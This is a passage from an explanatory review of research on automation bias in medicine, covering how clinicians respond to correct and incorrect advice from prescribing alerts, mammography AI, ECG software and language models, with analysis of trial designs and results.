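A study that tested her only on wrong advice would report a 15-point improvement. Over the same 1,000 cases, though, she now gets 902 right (837 with right advice and 65 with wrong advice), down from 905 before the course. Her total fell because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so the drop in her relative AI reliance from 75 to 65 percent outweighed the rise in her relative self-reliance from 62.5 to 81 percent.

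The course would reduce total errors if the software were wrong in more than about 12 percent of cases. At 10 percent, the clinician makes 15 fewer errors when the advice is wrong but 18 more when it is right. The course could still be worthwhile at that rate if the errors she avoids by not following wrong advice are at least 1.2 times as harmful as those she adds by rejecting right advice.

If the course had instead taught her to recognise wrong advice without making her doubt right advice, she would have got 920 cases right. Training therefore has to teach clinicians to tell right advice from wrong more accurately, and making them more suspicious of all advice does not do this.

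Clinicians can, to some extent, tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found some studies in which users agreed less often with incorrect AI recommendations than with correct ones. In the X-ray experiment, physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. A course could try to teach them to act on that doubt, for instance by looking again before they sign.

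People can accept more advice without getting better at judging it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions with and without a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. When a physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted its advice 77 percent of the time if a citation supported it, and 34 percent if not. When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted its advice 35 percent of the time with a supporting citation, and 92 percent without one. Physicians therefore accepted far more of both kinds of advice when a citation supported it, and the difference between how they treated correct and incorrect advice became smaller. The citations may not have caused the whole shift, because the answers that had them may have differed in other ways.

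### Is the machine the problem, or the advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that effects like these resemble the harm done by any wrong information, including a colleague's mistaken opinion. They were responding to *Trust or Verify?*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues that tested automation bias in physicians using a language model. If the objection is right, many experiments on "automation bias" have mostly measured the effect of bad advice on doctors, whatever its source.

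None of the three comparisons can isolate a machine effect on its own, because each changes the advice while keeping the machine as its source. An experiment has to present the same advice, right and wrong, as coming either from software or from a person. Suppose clinicians are right in 80 percent of cases unaided, 50 percent with wrong advice from software, and 55 percent with the same wrong advice from a colleague. Then 25 of the 30 percentage points lost are an effect of wrong advice in general, and only 5 are attributable to the software.

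Gaube and colleagues' 2021 X-ray experiment varied the stated source of the advice. Human experts wrote all of it, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group of physicians, and wrong advice was not significantly more damaging under one label than the other. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it no less.

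These results support the objection, at least for a single short encounter, but they do not rule out a small machine effect. The researchers' later experiment, which used only correct advice, hints at one. Physicians overall were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. The differences within each specialty were 3 to 4 percent and not statistically significant.

An AI label on eight X-rays also cannot reproduce the process Reichenbach and colleagues described, in which each correct output makes the next check seem less necessary. Testing that would require a long run of correct advice from the supposed software or colleague before the first wrong answer. Omission errors are also a problem for the objection. Clinicians may take a monitoring system's silence as evidence that a patient is well, but they would be unlikely to conclude the same from the silence of a colleague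 who had not seen the patient.

Even if the machine effect is zero, software changes when and how often physicians receive wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can offer a diagnosis before they have looked. Software can also offer one for every patient. The objection matters more for what a course should teach. If physicians respond to wrong advice in much the same way whoever gives it, they could practise with wrong advice from consultants as well as from software, and lessons on how the software works might add little.

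### When clinicians reject right advice

Zwaan and colleagues also distinguish four zones of interaction between clinicians and AI. One is the AI-dominant zone, where the software alone does better than the clinician and under-reliance can do more harm than over-reliance.

The invented clinician is close to this point. The software alone would get 900 of the 1,000 cases right, and with her it gets 905, because she corrects 50 of its errors but gets 45 cases wrong that it had right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing a human and an AI working together with each working alone, and with the best performance possible using the information from both. If she could always tell which of the two was right, they would get 980 cases right, so better discrimination could add up to 75.

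With more accurate software, she would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. If her behaviour stayed the same, her involvement would lower the number of right answers once the software was right in more than about 91 percent of cases. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 makes a similar argument about medicine as a whole, that where AI alone is consistently superior, having humans correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

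There is evidence that physicians fail to follow good advice. In the study of 736 paired answers, they adopted the model's correct advice in only 64 percent of cases where they were initially wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice in 65 percent of cases where they were initially right. The same physicians therefore under-relied on the model in 36 percent of the first set of cases and over-relied on it in 35 percent of the second, so a course that addressed only over-reliance would have left half of the problem unaddressed.

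*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without the model, and graders scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

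Later trials were more favourable to combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but took longer. In the other, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

These trials cannot show that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. A physician who types her own question may leave out a finding that the researchers included when they tested the model alone, and so get a worse answer. Training in how to write questions for the model would help her, while a physician who reads a correct answer and dismisses it needs practice in judging advice. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to save the model's responses to each physician and compare them with her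 final answer.

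## How often do clinicians follow wrong alerts, image readings and risk scores?

A systematic review of 74 studies by Goddard and colleagues (2012) estimated that wrong software advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The review covered several fields but concentrated on healthcare. Rosbach and colleagues, who cite the figure from a later review, note that the research behind it is limited and comes from areas such as ECG interpretation and drug administration. They also cite Goddard's finding that clinicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice at rates of 6 to 11 percent, depending on the medical discipline.

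Goddard's review is older than the AI systems that now read X-rays and mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion* gives no newer figure than the 26 percent. It appraises nine recent studies individually and does not combine the results of those on harm, because they examined different mechanisms with different designs. The experiments below also differ too much for their percentages to be ranked.

### Prescribing alerts

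Lyell and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student read nine short patient histories and prescribed a list of drugs for each patient in a simulation of a prescribing system. Every list included one drug the patient should not have had. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

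In three scenarios, the system warned about the dangerous drug. In three others, it gave no warning about that drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, which provided an unaided comparison for both omission and commission errors.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
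| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students could easily check the alerts against a standard drug reference included in the system. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check them, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

Students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs without alert software, so the missing alerts explain only part of the 77.8 percent miss rate. They added 28.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 58 percent. The false alarms added 57 points. However, the missing alerts and false alarms occurred in the same scenarios, and a student who had just dealt with one alert may have thought she had found the problem with that patient's list. Students might have missed fewer drugs if the software had failed to warn them but given no false alarms.

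Students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3 percent of scenarios. They often explained that the patient usually took the drug or that the condition needed treatment, but the drug could still be dangerous in either case.

The students' prescribing errors of every kind, including copying errors, totaled 320 with the alerts off, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones. If every error counts equally, the alerts would have reduced the total as long as they were right in more than about 60 percent of scenarios.

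In 2014, Goddard and colleagues tested practising clinicians, recording each prescription before and after the clinician saw advice from decision support software. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the participants prescribed for 20 hypothetical patients and that the advice improved their decisions in 13.1 percent of cases. But wrong advice also led general practitioners to change correct prescriptions to wrong ones. Lyell and colleagues describe this effect as significant.

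### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories guide follow-up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

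| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps are between readings made with right advice and readings made with wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so the gaps combine harm from wrong suggestions with help from right ones, as in Gaube's X-ray study.

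AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers interpret 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. It missed cancer in 14 of the cases and marked something in 14 others where there was no cancer.

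On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI, a drop equivalent to four or five of the 14 cancers. On the cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, however, specificity (the share that readers correctly identified as cancer-free) rose from 21 to 39 percent with the AI.

Lyell's students, by contrast, responded strongly to false alarms. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A prescribing alert warns that a drug is dangerous, while a mammography prompt marks a place that the reader can inspect, and its score may be low. On one normal mammogram, the AI's three prompts had scores of only 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. When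 the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no prompt or score to check.

Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small next to the 32-point drop in sensitivity. Perhaps the readers looked at some cancers without recognising them, as the Berlin students did with their readings, but we can't tell from these averages whether anyone looked at the tumour.

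The researchers suggest that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. But adding prompts would slow readers down. They took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, but even the most experienced group rated 37 percentage points fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Studies of other tasks also suggest that experience protects clinicians only partly, and they give some evidence of which kind of experience matters.

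In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to look for maceration, in which moisture softens the skin around a wound. The participants judged six photographs without help and then six with recommendations from an AI system. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants that this could happen.

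On average, participants agreed with 39 percent of the wrong recommendations, with "not sure" counted as half an agreement. People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29 percent, and the rest with 46 percent. After the researchers adjusted for profession, unaided performance and other factors, the trained group still agreed with wrong recommendations 12.5 percentage points less. After similar adjustments, physicians agreed with them 9 percentage points less than nurses. Age made no difference. People who thought the system more useful were more likely to agree with its errors.

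Some participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without the AI. Adjusting for unaided performance partly accounts for this, but six photographs are only a rough test of skill. Participants also chose whether to take wound-care training, so those who took it may already have been more careful.

Still, the result matters for course design because the certificate was in wound care, not AI. A warning that software makes mistakes is of little use to clinicians who cannot recognize a correct answer.

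Among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided judgments. But those who were more confident after seeing the advice relied on it more. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the software on (the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance), but their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy. Supervisors should not assume that a trainee who is certain of a software-aided answer has checked it.

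The clinicians most at risk from wrong advice may also gain the most from right advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and contrasts them with the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who were susceptible to wrong advice. A hospital that kept AI away from junior staff would lose much of the benefit. Senior staff can benefit too. In the pneumothorax study, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

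According to PSQH, clinicians rely less on technology as they gain clinical experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can desensitise them and lead them to doubt their instincts. An experiment that compares junior and senior clinicians on a few dozen images cannot show how either group changes after two years with the same software.

### Interruptions, complexity and time pressure

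Lyell and colleagues increased students' mental work in two ways, and neither had a detectable effect on how often students followed wrong alerts or missed errors that the system failed to flag. They had expected heavier mental work to increase automation bias. They interrupted students during some scenarios with a dose calculation that they had to finish before continuing. They also made some scenarios longer, with eight drugs and 17 pieces of information instead of three drugs and six pieces.

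This is weak evidence that workload is harmless. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen, which reminded students what to do next. The longer scenarios also may not have been much harder. With the alerts off, students missed the dangerous drug in 48.3 percent of the long scenarios and 45.8 percent of the short ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ward with several patients deteriorating at once would be a much tougher test of whether workload matters.

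Rosbach and colleagues had their 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, with a time limit on half of the images to test the effect of time pressure. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the patient may then receive the wrong treatment.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because one common DNA sequencing method needs at least that proportion. By this measure, wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate in 38 of 560 aided assessments, the 7 percent mentioned earlier. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the final estimates in these cases were further from the true value.

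Over the whole experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under the time limit. Counting only reversals misses most of this influence, because a shift from 30 to 60 percent doesn't cross the threshold but a shift from 26 to 24 percent does. A laboratory that monitored only reversals could conclude that time pressure was safe.

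### Do explanations help?

Developers often show the reasons for AI advice to make the advice easier to check. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. An AI model rated each possibility.

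The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the ratings and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps, coloured overlays that showed which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. Each clinician also judged two patients without AI as a baseline, according to HealthDay (2023).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time at baseline. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times the gain from the accurate model without heat maps.

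The heat maps for the model that relied on age highlighted bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, and left the lungs largely unmarked. This should have exposed the bias, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, and the heat maps did not restore the lost accuracy.

To use such a map, a clinician must know what the colours mean, notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the rating is worthless, and then make the diagnosis herself. A map from a better model is not much easier to use, because the model can base its rating on the right part of the lung and still give the wrong rating.

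Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Both studies tested explanations that highlight parts of an image, so other kinds, such as a list of the laboratory values behind a risk score, might do better.

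### Do clinicians learn from their patients?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians discover a tool's weaknesses by using it, in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. The 105 physicians in the first experiment had an average of 13 years' experience. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

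The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. But the physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

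The physicians' prescribing helps explain why they stayed mistaken despite the evidence. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the other 30, so they saw only about three "highly sensitive" patients go without the drug. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered under each label would think the AI had been right, but the difference came from treating one group more often.

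Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias combine with a "causal illusion", in which a treatment looks more effective than it is because both treatment and recovery are common. Consistent with this, physicians who gave more doses to the "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. This is only a correlation, and physicians may instead have given more doses because they thought the drug was more effective.

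In the second experiment, the drug had no effect in either group. The physicians still generally trusted the classification and did not realise the drug was useless.

An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, so being a physician offered no obvious protection. The comparison is a little unfair to physicians, because the disease was invented and they couldn't use their medical knowledge. They also had no reason to expect the AI to be wrong. The researchers didn't test how physicians would respond to the same labels from a human colleague.

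The results are discouraging for learning on the job, because the experiment gave physicians much better feedback than they would get in a hospital. They learned every patient's outcome immediately and saw all 60 patients in one sitting. In practice, the outcome may take months to appear, the patient may go elsewhere, and other treatments may obscure the drug's effect.

Feedback worked better in Reichenbach's life-support experiment, where a single case could expose a wrong diagnosis. In Vinas's experiment, roughly 70 percent of treated patients recovered in each group (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17), so physicians could not tell from any single patient that the labels were meaningless. They would have needed to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients. A physician is unlikely to track those rates in her head, but a hospital could calculate them from its records.

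Training could also provide the missing evidence before clinicians start using a tool. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration phase in which clinicians work through test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. They say that how to do this in practice is an open research question.

### From experiments to hospitals

Most of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital should accept from its software, and in many of them the researchers had written the advice themselves.

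| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Simulated prescribing system | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts on |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggestions attributed to an AI | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones |
| Chen's team | Commercial AI, on a set of cases rich in its errors | 28 of 60 |
| Kücking and colleagues | Recommendations presented as an AI's | 3 of 6 |
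| Rosbach and colleagues | Working AI model | Substantial errors in about half of 20 images |

Researchers need many wrong suggestions to get a result from a small number of clinicians, but the total harm depends heavily on how often suggestions are wrong. In the main part of Dratsch's experiment, where 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent of mammograms correctly. If only 3 percent had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the figure would have been 78 percent.

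Participants in these experiments would probably have behaved differently at work. Frequent errors can put people on their guard, so a short experiment full of mistakes may understate how readily clinicians follow a tool that has been right for months. But some participants in a web study may take less care because their mistakes harm no patients. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The best direct evidence from practice concerns ECG software. In the Swedish records described earlier, physicians left 36 of 89 false reports of atrial fibrillation or flutter (40 percent) uncorrected. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The software made these errors in the care of real patients, and researchers did not plant them. But neither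 figure comes with a comparison rate for clinicians reading ECGs without the software.

Some software in hospitals is also wrong as often as the software in the experiments. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. Clinicians had not recognised how inaccurate it was, probably because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The evaluation tested only the model, so it does not show how many clinicians were reassured when there was no alert or ignored alerts that were correct.

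The largest trial in live practice had much more encouraging results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists reading each one. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and the reading workload was 44 percent lower.

There were 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI should have been higher if radiologists had become complacent about mammograms the AI classified as normal. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to 18 percent, but it rules out a drop in sensitivity anywhere near as sharp as the one Chen's team saw on cancers the AI missed.

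The two results are compatible. Chen's team deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed, whereas in ordinary screening only a few women in every thousand have cancer, and the AI misses only some of those. Radiologists could therefore follow the AI in most of the cases where it is wrong and still find more cancers overall, because it helps them find others. The trial tested the whole screening program and did not measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice. To find out, a hospital would need to record the software's advice, the radiologist's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis, and then examine the cases in which the software was wrong.

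## Do physicians catch the errors of language models?

The ECG programs and mammography tools in these studies each do one job and produce a short output, whereas a language model takes a typed question on almost any clinical subject and answers in sentences, usually with reasons. In principle, the reasons should make its errors easier to catch, because they give clinicians an argument to check, which the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did not. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, describes such explanations as a key strength of these models because they can help a physician understand and verify a suggested diagnosis.

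However, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical exam questions, warns that a model's explanation may be a justification after the fact for an answer it would have given anyway. A physician who accepts a sound explanation may therefore have checked reasoning that played no part in producing the answer. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

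Language models also lack fixed operating limits. Researchers could run the Epic Sepsis Model on past hospital stays and count the cases it missed, so a hospital would know roughly what to expect from it. A language model's accuracy on one kind of question does not reliably predict its accuracy on another, and it can give different answers to the same question. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that its GPT-4 system could suggest different diagnoses to physicians who had entered the same case. These inconsistencies make it hard for a physician to learn the tool's weaknesses the way she might learn that an ECG program over-reports atrial fibrillation.

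Finally, a language model's wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. In the mammography study by Chen's team, low scores may have helped readers dismiss false marks, but a model's prose seldom comes with a score. A physician can still catch an error that contradicts the facts of the case. In Everett's trial, the model wrote that a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F had a fever, though the usual cutoff is 100.4°F. One physician pointed this out, and the model corrected the error.

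Omissions are harder to notice than incorrect statements because the physician has to think of the missing advice herself. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a Stanford study in which 76.6 percent of language models' severely harmful mistakes were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Trust or Verify?*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, directly tested whether physicians catch a language model's errors. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

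Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, they gave marks for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for the top diagnosis and for the proposed next steps. "Accuracy" therefore means the percentage of available marks, and a physician could lose marks even with the correct diagnosis. The trial reported accuracy for the top diagnosis separately.

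| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures come from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The plain averages differ by 11.6 and 14.4 points, somewhat less than the adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model.

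Both averages include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the raw loss in those cases was twice as large, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. The loss was presumably larger still among physicians who read the flawed recommendations, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the errors may also have lowered scores in the other cases, because a physician who spotted one might have distrusted good advice in the next case.

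The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, or they might have lost fewer than 14 if the course had made its graduates too comfortable with the tool. The result does show that physicians could still be badly misled after 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in critical evaluation.

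The trial also had no group working without AI, so, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment, part of the gap between the groups comes from help that the second group did not get in three cases. Those physicians might still have done better than they would have alone. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague, a comparison needed to address the objection by Zwaan and colleagues.

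### What the companion trial adds

A companion trial from the same Lahore group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without AI. Its 58 physicians, again all trained to use language models, worked through up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 percent on average and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The two groups took about the same time per case.

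The scores of one trial cannot serve as a baseline for the other. Physicians with an unmodified model scored 71.4 percent in one trial and 84.9 percent in the other, so something else must have differed, perhaps the difficulty of the cases or the way physicians got their advice. Comparing the two trials therefore cannot show that flawed advice is much better than none, even though physicians who received planted errors scored 73.3 percent.

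The companion trial's abstract says that the result underscores a critical need for AI education. The trial's design does not support this conclusion, because both groups had received the training and differed only in their access to the model. Training might explain why the Lahore group found a large benefit from a language model when Goh and colleagues had found almost none among American physicians. But Goh's physicians had far less room to improve, because their median score without the model was already 74 percent.

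In the companion trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. These physicians had been trained to use the model but, like those in Goh's trial, did not get its full benefit.

### Misleading advice and routine messages

Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4 percent of the decisions targeted by deliberately misleading advice, compared with 2.0 percent when the advice was sound.

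Physicians also miss errors in replies to patients drafted by language models, where the errors are not designed to test diagnostic skill. Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages, and a physician edits each draft before sending it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Yet 90 percent of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

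Medical Economics lists several possible reasons for such misses, including automation bias, assuming that the draft matches what one would have written, and fatigue from a heavy workload. Workload is a plausible cause because hospitals adopt these drafts to save time, and physicians would save much less if they checked every statement against the chart. The two-thirds figure would be more useful alongside the rate at which the same physicians make errors in replies they write themselves.

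### Are experienced physicians more vulnerable?

Francesco Branda and Massimo Ciccozzi, of the Campus Bio-Medico university in Rome, published a letter in *NEJM AI* about the Qazi trial. According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, Ciccozzi said that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the planted errors than their younger colleagues. Branda added that AI training sometimes makes the problem worse by creating a sense of competence that lowers vigilance.

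Branda's idea about training is plausible, but the trial cannot support it because everyone in it was trained. The claimed difference by experience is also uncertain because only 22 physicians received planted errors. If they were split evenly by experience, each group would have 11, and two or three unusual physicians could account for the difference. The trial's abstract does not report a difference by experience.

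Most of the other evidence suggests the opposite. Experience partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study and the pathologists in Rosbach's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of written breast-imaging cases, found that more advanced radiology residents were markedly better protected than junior ones. However, it included only 20 residents, and even senior residents have far less experience than a physician with 15 years in practice.

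Both findings could be true, because a senior physician may recognise a wrong diagnosis more easily but know less about how chatbots fail. To find out, a trial would have to recruit enough physicians at each level of seniority and measure their experience with language models separately. Until then, a hospital has no good reason to exempt its senior physicians from training or to single them out for it.

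### When the answer comes with sources

A common response to unreliable answers is to make the model cite its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August 2026, tested one such system, CORA. It searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then answers from the passages it finds and cites them. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

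Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The study's counts, unlike the overall accuracy figures, also let readers separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| CORA's answer | Answers by physicians | Correct before CORA | Correct after CORA |
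|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians changed 17 of their 48 initially correct answers to wrong ones. The only other such changes were six made when CORA agreed with the physician's initial answer, so those were not deference to a wrong answer. CORA also tended to fail on questions that the physicians found hard.

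In 15 of the 17 cases of deference, the physician had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer. No passage could have established a wrong answer, but a passage can be about the right disease or drug without settling the question. These physicians had read and rated every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, which is probably more than most would do in a busy clinic. Similarly, some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still accepted the false diagnosis.

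Relying on the citations was reasonable. When most raters thought that at least one passage supported the answer, CORA was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when they found no support. But nothing warns a physician when a passage seems to support a wrong answer. Telling physicians to check the sources would not have protected most of those who went wrong, because they needed to ask whether the passage ruled out the other options.

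The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Some of the improvement may also have come from thinking about the question again, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

### Asking the model first or second

If physicians defer to advice they have already read, committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's might be safer. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis of each case before giving their own. The other 43 first worked out their answers with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could see a synthesis that listed where physician and model agreed, where they differed,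 and the points for and against each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 75 percent before using the model, 82 percent when they used it as a second opinion and 85 percent when they saw its analysis first. The model alone averaged 87 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

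This is weak evidence that the model should go first. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the model did better than the physicians, so anything that drew physicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. If the model were often wrong, the same influence would lower them. The researchers suspect that advice is more persuasive when physicians see it before finishing their own assessment.

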